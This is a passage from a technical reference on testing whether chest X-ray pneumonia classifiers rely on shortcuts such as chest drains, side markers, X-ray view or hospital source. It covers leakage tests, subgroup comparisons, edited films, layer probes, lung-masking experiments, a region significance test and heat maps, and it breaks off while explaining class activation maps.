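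In 2020 Janizek and colleagues applied this test to a pneumonia classifier trained on CheXpert. The second model, a network with three hidden layers of 32 units, predicted the view from the score with fairly high accuracy. It predicted the patient's sex no better than chance, although sex is almost as easy to read from the film as view is. This is probably because pneumonia in the labels was almost twice as common on PA films as on AP films, but about equally common in men (2.39%) and women (2.42%), so using sex would not have helped the classifier.

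A score can also leak a nuisance when the classifier takes no shortcut. If pneumonia is more common in one group, a good classifier will give that group higher scores on average. Suppose that the classifier ignores the nuisance, so that sick patients get the same spread of scores in both groups, and so do healthy patients. Then the score separates the two groups with this AUC:

AUC for the nuisance = 0.5 + (difference in prevalence) × (AUC for pneumonia − 0.5)

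In the Stanford training films the prevalences were 3.9% and 2.1%, and the classifier's internal AUC for pneumonia was 0.791. The formula gives 0.5 + 0.018 × 0.291 = 0.505, so prevalence explains very little of the leak. The exact figure would differ for the test set, because the researchers had added pneumonia films to it. For the films from Mount Sinai and NIH, with prevalences of 34.2% and 1.2%, a classifier with an AUC of 0.80 and no shortcut would separate the hospitals with an AUC of about 0.60. A developer who expected 0.50 would wrongly conclude that the classifier was using which hospital a film came from.

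Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, describe the same problem for any audit based on correlations. They imagine a model that uses only lung opacities, and an auditor whose hospital puts a particular side marker on most of its pneumonia films. The model's scores will correlate with the marker, although adding or removing it would not change the scores.

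Repeating the leakage test separately on healthy and sick patients removes the effect of prevalence. A classifier that ignores the nuisance should then give about 0.5 in both groups. The published test on X-ray view pooled the two groups.

A leak within one label may have other explanations. Among patients labelled negative for pneumonia, those who had a bedside film are more likely to have fluid on the lungs from heart failure, which can raise the pneumonia score for medical reasons. Comparing patients with similar other findings reduces this problem. Finding no leak doesn't prove that the classifier ignores the feature, because the feature may raise some patients' scores and lower others', and a test with few pneumonia films will detect only large effects. The test also works only for features that someone has recorded.

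### Comparing films with and without the feature

The best-known example of a subgroup test concerns pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in which air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it by inserting a chest drain, a tube that is visible on later X-rays. Many X-rays labelled as pneumothorax therefore show patients already diagnosed and treated.

A network trained on NIH films had an AUC of 0.940 on films with drains and 0.770 on films without them (Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, cited in Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026, *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*). The second figure matters more to a hospital, because patients without drains are the ones who may still need a diagnosis. For pneumonia, developers can compare the AUC for patients with and without a breathing tube, or for films from portable and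 fixed machines.

A gap like this is strong reason to suspect that the classifier relies on the drains, but the groups may differ in other ways. For example, patients with drains may have had larger lung collapses, which are easier to see.

A small gap in AUC between films with and without the feature can also mislead, depending on which healthy films are in each group. Suppose a classifier adds the same amount to the score of every film with a drain. If the test compares sick patients with drains against only healthy patients with drains, the added amount cancels out. The AUC within each group can then be high even though the classifier misses sick patients without drains and raises false alarms for healthy patients with them. Developers should therefore also compare scores, or errors at a fixed threshold, in four groups: sick and healthy patients, each with and without the feature.

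Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024) compared scores in this way in *Slicing Through Bias*. Their pneumothorax classifiers gave higher scores to films with drains in both NIH and CheXpert, for both sexes, and for patients with and without a collapsed lung. Drains also explained much of a difference in performance between men and women. Among CheXpert patients without a collapsed lung, 23.0% of men and 14.7% of women had a drain. When the researchers made the share of films with drains equal for both sexes, the difference in AUC was no longer statistically significant. A developer who finds a gap between men and women, or between two wards, should check whether tubes or machines account for it.

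Subgroup tests normally require a list of suspects, but Olesen and colleagues also searched for unknown ones. They took the classifier's internal summary of each film, grouped similar summaries with a clustering program, and ranked the groups by the average squared difference between score and label. Then they looked at films from the best and worst groups. For atelectasis, in which part of the lung loses its air, they noticed the cables of heart monitors:

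| Patients | Films with cables, best group | Films with cables, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| With atelectasis | 99% | 50% |
| Without atelectasis | 10% | 95% |

The classifier did well where cables and disease appeared together and badly where they didn't. The researchers, who are not radiologists, labelled 100 films per group themselves. This takes far less work than labelling a whole collection, but it can reveal only features that people can see.

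### Editing the film and watching the score

Developers can test a suspected feature more directly by changing only that feature on an X-ray and running the classifier again. If the score changes, the classifier is responding to the edit. For example, they can paste in a side marker from another hospital. Any pasted patch may affect the score, so developers also need a control, such as random patches of the same size.

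Adding a disease to an X-ray is harder and requires an image generator. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes a free tool that takes a real chest X-ray and a short text such as "middle lobe pneumonia", and returns an altered version of the same patient's X-ray. It combines an existing generator of artificial chest X-rays with a general image-editing program, without further training.

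To check the tool, the researchers chose 100 MIMIC-CXR films with no recorded abnormality and made eight versions of each. Two readers each assessed 400 of the 800 images without knowing the text used to generate them. The readers judged 93% of the images realistic. They saw the requested finding in 89% of the images for pneumonia and in 92% to 99% for an enlarged heart, fluid in the lungs (edema), fluid around the lung, a hernia and a lung mass. Emphysema and small nodules appeared less reliably, so the researchers dropped them.

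They then tested four published classifiers on seven films per patient: the original and six versions with one added finding each. They converted every score to a percentile among that classifier's scores for the whole collection, because the classifiers use different scales. In all four, adding one finding also raised the scores for others. In ElixrB, a large pretrained model from Google, the scores for pneumonia and edema were especially sensitive, moving by 58 to 75 percentile points. Ark+, another large pretrained model, was the least affected overall, but adding a lung mass still raised its scores for all the other findings by 20 to 58 points.

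Cooke and colleagues conclude that the classifiers use the presence of any disease as a shortcut to the rest. This is plausible, but the size of the effect is uncertain for several reasons:

- The tool often adds things that nobody requested. An enlarged heart appeared in 35% to 50% of the images made for most other findings, and in 92% of those made for edema. A classifier that reports such a heart is right.
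- Some findings do look alike, such as edema and pneumonia.
- The comparison was with the untouched original. A fairer control would pass the film through the generator without adding a disease, because the generator may leave traces that people can't see.
- The readers saw no real films among the edited ones, so the 93% may be too high.

Editing one feature of an X-ray can also accidentally change the view. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) warns that its editing model may turn an AP film into a PA film, or the reverse, so its evaluation checks the view of every edited image before choosing a disease classifier for it. Anyone who uses edited films to test for shortcuts should check the view, markers and tubes before and after the edit.

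Cooke and colleagues also used edited films for training. They combined 65,315 real NIH films with 136,000 synthetic ones and compared the resulting model with existing ones. These are the AUCs for pneumonia:

| Test films | Existing model trained on NIH films | Model trained with edited films | Ark+ | ElixrB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
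| PadChest | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| CheXpert | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.67 |

The gain was 0.06 on NIH films and 0.02 to 0.03 elsewhere. The existing model had used a different split of the NIH films, which probably inflates its result there. In the editing test, the new model reacted much less to unrelated findings. But it had learned from edited films one disease at a time, and it now tended to underrate a second disease when one was already present.

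### Probing the internal layers

A network processes an X-ray in a series of layers, each of which turns the previous layer's output into a new internal summary. A probe is a very simple classifier that developers train on one layer's summary without changing the network. Probes at several layers show where information about a disease or a non-medical feature becomes easy to extract.

In August 2026 Pedersen and colleagues looked for shortcuts in MedCLIP, a model pretrained on chest X-rays and medical text. They attached 17 probes to its image network and trained them to detect collapsed lungs in NIH films, and collapsed lungs and enlarged hearts in PadChest films. They measured each probe's confidence, meaning how far its predicted probability was from 0.5. They looked for patterns seen in earlier experiments with artificial shortcuts, where confidence jumped in late layers when the shortcut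 was a small object, such as a colored square, and in early layers when it was noise spread over the whole film.

The last probe had AUCs of 0.839 for collapsed lungs in NIH, 0.875 for collapsed lungs in PadChest and 0.905 for enlarged hearts. Its predicted probabilities were too extreme in all three tasks. The confidence curves gave mixed evidence of shortcuts:

- In the NIH films, the groups separated only from the 13th of the 16 blocks of layers. Among patients without a collapsed lung, confidence was higher for those with a drain. This fits a small object that the network recognises late.
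- For collapsed lungs in PadChest, confidence jumped at the third block, which would fit noise from the scanner. But one of the two scanner makes had only four positive test films, and its films also had an "R" marker in the corner.
- For enlarged hearts, the curves for the two scanner makes were similar and showed no clear sign of a shortcut.

The AUC in the NIH films was 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without them, a far smaller gap than in the earlier NIH result. The model may still rely on drains, because both groups included healthy films. If a drain raised the scores of healthy and diseased films alike, the AUC within the drain group might not change. The drain labels were also poor. Software produced the labels for patients without a collapsed lung, and the labels missed a drain in three of the five films that the researchers inspected.

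The study did not test pneumonia. A probe may also extract information that the network's final layer does not use. To show that the classifier uses this information, developers have to change the internal summary and see whether the output changes.

Two studies from 2026 come closer to this. Janizek and colleagues look for the direction in a model's internal summary that corresponds to a visual concept, and calculate how much a small step in that direction changes the model's score. In artificial tests where a misleading feature's relation to the label had changed, the method correctly identified whether the feature raised or lowered the score in 92% of cases, compared with 18% for a method based on correlations. It failed for concepts defined by position, such as left or right, so it may miss shortcuts that depend on where something is on the film. It also requires access to the model's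 internals, which companies often don't give to hospitals, whereas subgroup tests and edited films need only the scores.

In *DDxBasis*, Huang, McKay and Durr (2026) instead build a classifier whose score is an exact sum of contributions from a few groups of visual features. They flag a group if its strongest association is with a non-medical property such as the X-ray view, and treat the flag only as a reason for further tests. When they planted a strong shortcut in the data, it ended up in one group. Removing that group raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points on images where the shortcut was misleading.

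### Large pretrained models

Large pretrained models have the same problem. ElixrB and Ark+ both reacted to unrelated findings in the RoentMod test, and MedCLIP showed signs of using drains. Huang and colleagues built their classifier on DINOv3, a large general image model, and found that it used the view as a shortcut on NIH films. In 2026, Janizek and colleagues used a model that handles both text and images to separate normal from abnormal CheXpert films, and "wiring" was one of the most influential concepts. The films that matched it best showed pacemaker wires and heart monitor leads.

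Such models can still be more accurate at a new hospital. Ark+ was not trained on PadChest, yet its AUC for pneumonia there was 0.88, compared with 0.67 for the ordinary NIH model. A developer who starts from a large model may therefore get a better classifier, but still has to run the same tests on it.

### The audit of COVID-19 detectors

In 2020, many groups published classifiers that seemed to detect COVID-19 pneumonia on chest X-rays almost perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt and audited such detectors in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; final version in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2021).

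Most of the published detectors were trained on X-rays with COVID-19 from one source and X-rays without it from another, so any difference between the sources, however trivial, predicted the disease. The researchers built Dataset I the same way. Its positive X-rays came from GitHub-COVID, a collection that volunteers had assembled from websites and figures in scientific papers. For Dataset II, the researchers looked for more closely matched X-rays, with both positives and negatives from the Valencia region of Spain and the same research team.

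| Dataset | Collection | Films | Films with COVID-19 | AP films |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | NIH ChestX-ray14 | 112,120 | 0 | 40.0% |
| I | GitHub-COVID | 408 | 312 | 26.0% |
| II | PadChest | 96,270 | 0 | 4.7% |
| II | BIMCV-COVID-19+ | 1,596 | 1,596 | 58.1% |

DeGrave and colleagues trained the same kind of network on each dataset and tested it on both. The network trained on Dataset I had an AUC of 0.992 on new patients from that dataset and 0.76 on Dataset II. For the network trained on Dataset II, the AUC fell from 0.995 to 0.70. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so the first network lost nearly half of its advantage over guessing and the second lost about 60%.

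The Spanish data did not fix the problem because each label still had its own source. PadChest came from one hospital, and the COVID-19 films came from several hospitals and a later period. The views also differed, so a rule that labels every AP film COVID-19 and every PA film healthy would have an AUC of 0.5 + (0.581 − 0.047) / 2 = 0.77 on Dataset II. The same rule would score about 0.43, worse than guessing, on Dataset I, where AP films are rarer in the GitHub collection than in the NIH one. A fair dataset needs patients with and without the disease from the same hospitals, machines and months.

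DeGrave and colleagues checked other explanations for the drop. Two simpler kinds of model did no better, with external AUCs between 0.49 and 0.70. Another possible explanation was that the labels differed. The Spanish ones came from laboratory tests, so some positive films might show nothing abnormal. But when they counted only patients in whom a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19, the external AUC of the network trained on those films rose only from 0.70 to 0.74.

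The researchers then edited films to find out which features the networks used. Heat maps had highlighted the side markers and shoulders. In one experiment they swapped the markers of a positive and a negative film, and in another they moved the shoulders of a negative film to the top corners, where they usually appear on positive films. The networks output log odds, which the table also shows as probabilities.

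| Edit | Log odds before and after | Probability of COVID-19 before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Marker from the positive film pasted onto the negative one | −13.86 to −0.01 | About 1 in a million to 50% |
| Marker from the negative film pasted onto the positive one | 10.00 to 4.37 | 99.995% to 98.8% |
| Shoulders of a negative film moved to the top corners | −11.24 to −4.77 | About 13 in a million to 0.8% |

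As a control, they repeated each edit with 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive film's score as much as the marker did, and only four raised the negative film's score more than the marker did. The result for the shoulders was the same. This is good evidence that the networks used both features. But at a threshold of 50%, none of these edits would clearly have reversed the diagnosis, so the networks must also have used other features.

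An image generator gave some idea of which non-medical features the detectors used. The researchers trained it to make negative films look positive, and positive films look negative. It changed the paleness of the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but it often also changed markers, written notes and the brightness of the image borders. The detectors usually assigned the altered films to the other class. Because the generator changed all these features at once, the experiment does not show how much each one affected the classification.

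Part of the external AUC may also come from shortcuts. The difference in shoulder position existed in both datasets, so a network that relied on it would benefit in the external test too. Networks trained to identify sex or view kept an AUC of about 0.95 or more on the other dataset, so a detector could also use those features at a new hospital. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. The experiments support a large role for shortcuts, but they don't show exactly how much of the AUC comes from shortcuts and how much from disease.

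The score-leakage test would have helped little here. Dataset II had no healthy patients from the COVID-19 collection and no COVID-19 patients from PadChest, so nobody could compare the sources within one label. Many methods for correcting shortcuts fail for the same reason. Janizek explained in an account by the Allen School (2021), the researchers' computer science department, that techniques for weaker associations don't work when the data source and the disease match perfectly.

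Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) showed in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* that contrast and sharpness, which affect the whole film, can act as shortcuts in COVID-19 datasets, so removing the visible clues would not have been enough either.

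## Testing reliance on the lungs by hiding parts of the image

Most of the tests above target a specific suspected shortcut, such as a side marker or a chest drain. Because pneumonia affects the lungs, developers can also hide the lungs, or hide everything else, and measure how well the classifier still separates patients with pneumonia from those without it. This requires an outline of the lungs but no list of possible shortcuts.

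### Covering films for a finished model, and training a new one on covered films

In the first version of the test, developers take a trained classifier, black out the lungs on every test X-ray and measure the AUC again. They don't change the network's weights, so the result applies to that classifier. If the AUC barely falls, the classifier can predict the label from the rest of the image.

In the second version, researchers black out the lungs in the training films as well as the test films, and train a new network. If its AUC on the covered test films is well above 0.5, the rest of the film holds information about the label. This doesn't show that an ordinary classifier uses that information, because one trained on the same films with the lungs visible may have relied on the lungs instead.

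Suppose a hospital's portable machines print a small label in one corner, and portable films show pneumonia more often. A network trained on films with the lungs hidden will probably learn to use the label, because little else in those films helps predict pneumonia. A classifier trained on full films may rely on the label heavily, slightly or not at all, and the second test can't show which.

### The PadChest experiment

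In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) ran both versions on PadChest, the collection from Alicante. After excluding side views and films without a usable lung mask, they had 93,203 films. The five labels they studied were pneumonia, atelectasis, an enlarged heart, fluid around the lung and collapsed lung. The masks came from a set of 657,566 computer-drawn outlines described in *CheXmask Database* (Gaggion, Mosquera and colleagues, 2024).

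The researchers prepared five versions of every film:

- Full: the whole film.
- No lungs: black inside the outline of the lungs.
- No lung box: black inside a rectangle around the lungs, which hides the heart as well.
- Only lungs: black outside the outline.
- Only lung box: black outside the rectangle.

For each version, they trained five networks of the same design on different parts of the training data. They tested every network on all five versions of the test films, which gives 25 pairings of training and test masks. Pairings with the same mask show how much information the visible part holds. Tests on covered films also show which parts of the image the networks trained on full films use.

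When the networks trained and tested on images with the same mask, they did fairly well on every version. Their lowest AUC for pneumonia was 0.74, with the lung box hidden. As a baseline, the researchers fitted a simple statistical model, logistic regression, to each patient's birth year, sex and X-ray view, and its AUC for pneumonia was 0.60. The area around the box therefore contains more information about the pneumonia label than this baseline could get from those three facts. But the baseline may be too weak, because it assumes that risk changes steadily with birth year, whereas pneumonia is most common in small children and old people, and PadChest covers all ages.

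The networks trained on full films did better on all five labels with the lungs removed than with only the lungs left. For fluid around the lung, Sourget and colleagues report an AUC of 0.86 without the lungs and 0.47 with only the lungs. For pneumonia, the AUC with only the lungs was also close to 0.5 or below it. Results improved a lot when the networks could see the whole lung box, with an AUC of 0.91 for fluid around the lung.

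The researchers also enlarged the masks step by step. When the masks hid the lungs, performance on most labels dropped most sharply only once they covered most of the film, and the AUC for pneumonia stayed above 0.5 until nothing was visible. When the masks hid the area outside the lungs, the networks did about as well as on full films only if a wide margin around the lungs was also visible. These results suggest that the networks use features close to the lungs, and sometimes features at the border of the film.

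To find out whether a doctor could also diagnose the covered images, the researchers gave 75 images to a radiology resident with five years of experience. Each combination of label and mask had three images, which the model had given a high, a middling and a low score. The images without lungs included 35 cases of the five conditions, and the resident found two. Both were in images with the lungs hidden along their outline, and one was an enlarged heart, which is still visible in such an image. The resident wasn't told the X-ray view and commented that some diagnoses depended on it.

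This is good evidence that the networks were not using the signs doctors normally use. But it comes from one resident reading only a few pneumonia films. The resident had practised on just ten images, whereas some of the networks had trained on tens of thousands of covered films. The networks might also have found real signs of disease that radiologists don't look for.

The high AUCs without lungs may have another explanation. The paper describes an 80/20 split of the images and doesn't mention keeping each patient's films together, so the networks may have recognised some patients by their shoulders or spine.

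### The same networks at another hospital

Sourget and colleagues then tested the networks on 22,004 films from ChestX-ray14. These are the average AUCs for pneumonia:

| Training films from PadChest | AUC on full ChestX-ray14 films |
|---|---|
| No lung box | 0.52 |
| No lungs | 0.55 |
| Full | 0.62 |
| Only lung box | 0.59 |
| Only lungs | 0.55 |

The performance of the networks trained without the lung box fell from 0.74 to 0.52, hardly better than guessing. This fits the idea that they had learned features specific to the hospital in Alicante. However, the test films were all uncovered, so both the hospital and the kind of image were new to these networks. Covering the ChestX-ray14 films in the same way would have separated the two effects.

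Restricting training to the lungs did not help either. The networks trained on full X-rays did best, and those trained on only the lungs did no better than those trained with the lungs hidden. A model that sees only the lungs will therefore not necessarily transfer well. The labels came from different reports and software, which lowers every figure in the table.

A smaller study, *Self-Supervised Curricular Deep Learning for Chest X-Ray Image Classification* (2023), had a similar result for COVID-19 pneumonia within one dataset. De Andrés Tamé, Sirotkin and colleagues trained networks to distinguish X-rays with typical signs of COVID-19 pneumonia from X-rays without pneumonia. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, which would be 50% for guessing.

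| Starting weights | Full films | Lungs cut out | Share of the advantage over guessing that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 83.69% | 71.83% | 65% |
| From everyday photographs | 82.75% | 75.31% | 77% |

These networks were retrained on images with the lungs hidden, so the figures show how much useful information the rest of the film contains, not how much of it the original networks used. The dataset also combines two collections, so some of the remaining accuracy may come from recognising which collection an image belongs to.

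### What else changes when the lungs are covered

Covering the lungs with a mask removes their pixels, but also creates an unusual image with a lung-shaped hole. Developers need controls for both effects and for errors in the mask.

A network trained on full films may fail when everything outside the lungs is blacked out, even if it normally relies on the lungs, because it wasn't trained on such images. Sourget and colleagues' results point to this problem. Networks trained on only the lungs reached at least 0.74 for pneumonia, so the lungs in those films contained useful information, but networks trained on full films extracted almost none of it. They may have learned to predict pneumonia without using the lungs, or the black surroundings may have disrupted their predictions.

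Sourget and colleagues also compared the network's internal summary of each pneumonia film before and after covering. Similarity was 0.90 with the lungs hidden and 0.76 with only the lungs showing, where 1 means that the two summaries point in the same direction. This suggests that the films showing only the lungs were the least like the network's training images, which could explain part of their low AUC. The researchers caution against relying heavily on these similarities, because in a parallel experiment on eye photographs, similarity did not follow the same pattern as AUC.

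The color used to cover the lungs also matters. Healthy lungs are dark on an X-ray, so a network may treat blacked-out lungs as very clear ones and lower every score, which the AUC alone might not reveal. Developers should therefore repeat the test with gray or blurred patches, and cover areas of the same size elsewhere on the film as a control. Filling the area with artificial tissue is more realistic. Cooke and colleagues used an image generator to add diseases in this way, and Sourget and colleagues point to RadEdit, a program that lets the user mark one area to change and another to preserve. As with other edited films, the controls should also go through the generator.

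A precise mask also leaves the outline of the lungs visible. The outline shows how deeply the patient breathed in and whether fluid has filled the lower corners of the chest. It may even show the pneumonia, because the mask will have a dent wherever the segmentation program mistakes a pale, diseased patch of lung for tissue outside it.

The eye experiment shows how easily a network can use the size of a mask. The task was to detect glaucoma, which the size of the optic disc alone does not indicate. When the researchers slightly enlarged the masks in only one of the two patient groups, the AUC of networks trained on the disc alone rose from 0.78 to 1.0. A rectangle hides the outline of the lungs, but in the PadChest experiment its size and position still varied from film to film. Using the same rectangle on every film removes this clue. Developers can also train a network on the black-and-white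 masks alone to test how well it can predict the diagnosis from their shape.

Masks can also miss diseased lung, which then stays visible when the lungs are supposedly hidden. Sourget and colleagues kept only masks with an estimated Dice score above 0.7, as the makers of the masks recommend. This score measures the overlap between two areas:

Dice = 2 × (shared area) / (area of the mask + area of the true lung)

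A Dice score of 0.7 allows large errors. If a mask lies entirely inside the true lung and covers a fraction a of it, then 2a / (1 + a) = 0.7, so a = 0.54 and the mask misses 46% of the lung. Most masks are probably much better, but those of patients with severe pneumonia may be among the worst, because the disease hides the edge of the lung. Excluding films with poor masks doesn't solve the problem if it removes the sickest patients.

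Developers should compare a sample of the masks with hand-drawn ones, separately for films with and without pneumonia. *POLCOVID* offers hand-drawn masks for 4,003 Polish films, 1,124 from NIH and 370 from Guangzhou. The segmentation program may also do worse at a new hospital. *Cross Dataset Analysis of Domain Shift in CXR Lung Region Detection* studies this problem with five collections of hand-drawn masks.

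Even a perfect outline of the visible lungs leaves out some real signs of disease. Part of the left lung lies behind the heart, and the lowest parts of both lungs lie behind the domes of the diaphragm. Pneumonia there can make the heart or diaphragm look paler or blur its edge. Fluid around the lung may also lie outside the outline. An enlarged heart and fluid around the lung, two of the labels in the PadChest experiment, are poor tests of shortcuts when only the lungs are hidden, because their real signs can remain visible.

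Using a mask wider than the lungs helps. *Hybrid ConvNeXtV2–ViT Architecture with Ontology-Driven Explainability and Out-of-Distribution Awareness* combines the lung and heart outlines into one mask. It also shrinks the lung mask and subtracts the result from the original, which leaves a band just inside the lung's edge. Enlarging the lung mask and subtracting the original gives a band just outside the lung. If hiding this outer band lowers the AUC much more than hiding an equal area at the film's border, the classifier may be using fluid or part of the lung that the mask missed.

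A lung mask doesn't remove shortcuts inside the lungs. A chest drain, which Pedersen and colleagues call a typical shortcut for collapsed lungs, often lies across the lung on the film. Scanner noise covers the whole image, and Compton and colleagues could identify which dataset an image came from using a small central square. Changing the mask's outline doesn't fix this, so developers have to compare films with and without drains and test the model at other hospitals.

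### A significance test for a region

If hiding part of the film lowers the AUC from 0.80 to 0.78, the drop may be due to chance. Dai, Shen and Pan (2022) developed a formal test for this in *Significance Tests of Feature Relevance for a Black-Box Learner*. The null hypothesis is that the best possible model without the hidden region would have the same average loss as the best possible model with it. With the loss from the first section of this reference, this means that the region adds no information about the label beyond what the rest of the film provides.

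The main version of the test works like this:

1. Divide the films into a large training set and a smaller test set.
2. Train one network on the full training films, and another on the same films with the region replaced by a constant, such as black.
3. For each test film, subtract the second network's loss from the first network's loss, and add a little random noise. Call the result d.
4. With m test films, calculate Λ = √m × (average of d) / (standard deviation of d).
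5. The p-value is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below Λ.

For example, if d averages −0.02 over 400 films with a standard deviation of 0.2, then Λ = 20 × (−0.02) / 0.2 = −2, and p is about 0.023. This is below the usual 5% level, so we conclude that the region helps prediction.

The test adds noise because, when the region is irrelevant, the two networks have almost the same loss on every film. The standard deviation then shrinks towards zero, and small training errors can make Λ look large. In simulations with an irrelevant region, the test without noise gave false positives in 8.3% of runs with 2,000 samples and 19.3% with 10,000. With noise, the rate was between 5.3% and 6.1%. The two-split test instead compares the networks on separate halves of the test set and needs no noise, but it misses more real effects. Developers can also repeat either test on several random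 splits and combine the p-values.

Dai and colleagues tried the tests on 5,863 X-rays labelled as pneumonia or normal, the same number and labels as in the Guangzhou children's set. They cropped the X-rays to the lung area and hid one fixed rectangle at a time, covering the left lung, the right lung, or a strip between them that they expected to be irrelevant.

| Test | Left lung, p | Middle strip, p | Right lung, p |
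|---|---|---|---|
| One split | 0.026 | 0.995 | 0.021 |
| Two splits | 0.212 | 0.561 | 0.065 |
| One split, combined over repeats | 0.041 | 0.635 | 0.075 |
| Two splits, combined over repeats | 0.054 | 0.754 | 0.084 |

Only the simple one-split test found both lungs significant at the 5% level. Dai and colleagues write that the combined one-split test also did, but they report a p-value of 0.075 for the right lung.

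The lungs could still matter a lot to the model despite these weak results, because hiding one lung left the other visible, and pneumonia in both lungs makes either one partly redundant. Similarly, in the researchers' experiment on facial expressions, hiding one eye had no significant effect (p = 0.158 and 0.355), but hiding both did (p = 0.006). Hiding both lungs together would be a more useful test of a pneumonia model, but the published example did not include it.

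A significant result is evidence only that the region adds information to the rest of the film. The test trains a new network on the covered films, so it doesn't show what an existing classifier uses. It also doesn't show whether the added information is a sign of disease, since scanner noise between the ribs could produce the same result. The test assumes that both networks come close to the best possible performance. In one simulation with networks that were too small, the combined one-split test gave false positives 14% of the time.

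### Comparing the regions that two models use

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) introduces another method, OSCAR, which looks for parts of the X-ray where a disease classifier behaves like a model that recognises the nuisance. It needs three models: the classifier under test, a model trained to predict the nuisance, and a baseline classifier trained on data in which the nuisance and the disease are unrelated.

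For every test film and every model, the researchers make a heat map, divide it into blocks and rank the blocks by importance. A model's profile is the median rank of each block across all films. The researchers use regression to remove whatever the baseline's profile explains from the profiles of the classifier and the nuisance model, then correlate what is left. A high correlation means that, relative to the baseline, the classifier favors the same blocks as the nuisance model. Multiplying the two leftover values for each block shows which blocks contribute most to the correlation.

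Their chest X-ray example used CheXpert films, with fluid around the lung as the disease and sex as the nuisance variable. Of the tested classifier's 10,000 training films, 4,975 showed women with fluid, 4,975 showed men without it, and 50 broke this pattern. The correlation was between 0.90 and 0.92 for one network design and between 0.76 and 0.80 for another. It fell towards zero as the researchers added more films that broke the pattern.

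In the first design, a simple classifier could predict sex from the internal summary almost equally well in the skewed model (AUC 0.924) and the balanced one (AUC 0.909). This test therefore could not show which model used the shortcut, whereas OSCAR's correlation clearly differed between them. The important blocks were spread over much of the film, so hiding a small region would not have removed the shortcut. They may have been spread this widely because breast tissue casts a wide shadow.

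OSCAR has not yet been shown to find a hospital shortcut in a pneumonia model. The association in the CheXpert example was far stronger than most developers will meet, and the method depends on heat maps, which have their own problems. It also requires that the nuisance be recorded and that the films line up well enough for a given block to show the same body part on each. The published p-values probably overstate the evidence, because they come from shuffling the blocks at random even though neighboring blocks have similar values.

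The researchers also tried to correct the classifiers by giving less weight to the suspicious blocks. On CheXpert, this raised worst-group accuracy from 25.9% to 30.3% for one design but lowered it from 34.6% to 33.4% for the other. The maps are therefore more useful for choosing which regions to hide or edit next than for correcting a model.

### A protocol for a pneumonia model

The following protocol combines the two versions of the test with the controls above:

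1. Set aside test patients from the training hospitals and from at least one other hospital. Keep each patient's films together, and choose the masks and comparisons before looking at any results.
2. Draw lung masks with a segmentation program. Ask a radiologist to check a random sample from each hospital, half with pneumonia and half without, and report how often the mask misses diseased lung.
3. Prepare a wide mask that covers the lungs, the heart and a band around them. Also choose one fixed rectangle for the central region, large enough to cover the lungs on nearly all films.
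4. Run the finished classifier on the full films, then with the wide mask hidden, with the rectangle hidden, and with control patches of similar total area hidden outside the lungs as far as space allows. Use at least two kinds of filling. Report the AUC and the average change in score for sick and healthy patients separately.
5. Swap the borders of films between patients while keeping the central rectangle in place. Do this once with a film that has the same label and once with a film that has the opposite label. Both swaps leave a visible seam, so the difference between their effects on the score shows how much the border matters while the lungs are visible.
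6. Train new networks on films with the rectangle hidden, on films with only the rectangle showing, and on the black-and-white lung masks alone. Train each at least five times with different random starts. Fit a flexible model to age, sex, view and ward as a baseline.
7. Test the new networks at the other hospital on films covered in the same way. Repeat the internal test within a single hospital and a single view, so that neither can explain the result.

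Steps 4 and 5 concern the classifier the hospital may use, and step 6 concerns the films. Confidence intervals should be computed by resampling patients, not films, and should include one for the difference between two AUCs on the same patients.

| Result | What it supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The finished model keeps most of its AUC with the wide mask hidden | It can predict the label from outside the lungs | Whether it does so when the lungs are visible |
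| Its AUC falls to about 0.5 with the wide mask hidden, but not with control patches | It depends on the pixels in and around the lungs | Whether it uses signs of disease there or scanner traces and tubes |
| It fails when only the lungs are visible | Little, until a network trained on such films does well | Whether it ignores the lungs or the black surroundings confuse it |
| Scores move towards the label of the film that supplied the border | It uses the border even when the lungs are visible | How much accuracy it would lose at a new hospital |
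| A new network trained without the central region beats the baseline | The border holds information about the label | Whether the finished model uses that information |
| That network does well internally but fails on covered films from elsewhere | What it learned from the border does not transfer to that hospital | Whether the finished model will fail there too |
| A new network trained on only the central region does well internally | The central region holds enough information to predict the label | Whether that information is medical, and whether it transfers |

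## Testing reliance on the lungs with heat maps

A heat map colors each part of a film by its estimated contribution to the classifier's score. It needs only the original film, whereas covering parts of the film means running the classifier many times on images unlike those in its training set. Many papers on chest X-ray classifiers print a few heat maps as examples. Recent studies give little support for concluding that a classifier uses the lungs because the warm colors lie on them, though readers tend to draw that conclusion.

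### How class activation maps and Grad-CAM work

Many chest X-ray classifiers, including the common design DenseNet-121, end in the same way. The last image layer produces a stack of small grids, one for each feature the network has learned. For a film of 320 by 320 pixels, DenseNet-121 produces 1,024 grids of 10 by 10 cells. The value A_k(u,v) is the strength of feature k in the cell at row u and column v. The network averages each grid, multiplies the average by a weight w_k for pneumonia, and adds a constant b:

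z = b + Σ_k w_k · (average of A_k)

The result z is the score in log odds, which a fixed formula converts to a probability. A class activation map (CAM) uses the same weights but skips the averaging:

M(u,v) = Σ_k w_k · A_k(u,v)

Software then enlarges the map to the size of the film and colors it. The smooth blobs make the map look more detailed than it is, since each original cell covers a square of 32 by 32 pixels.

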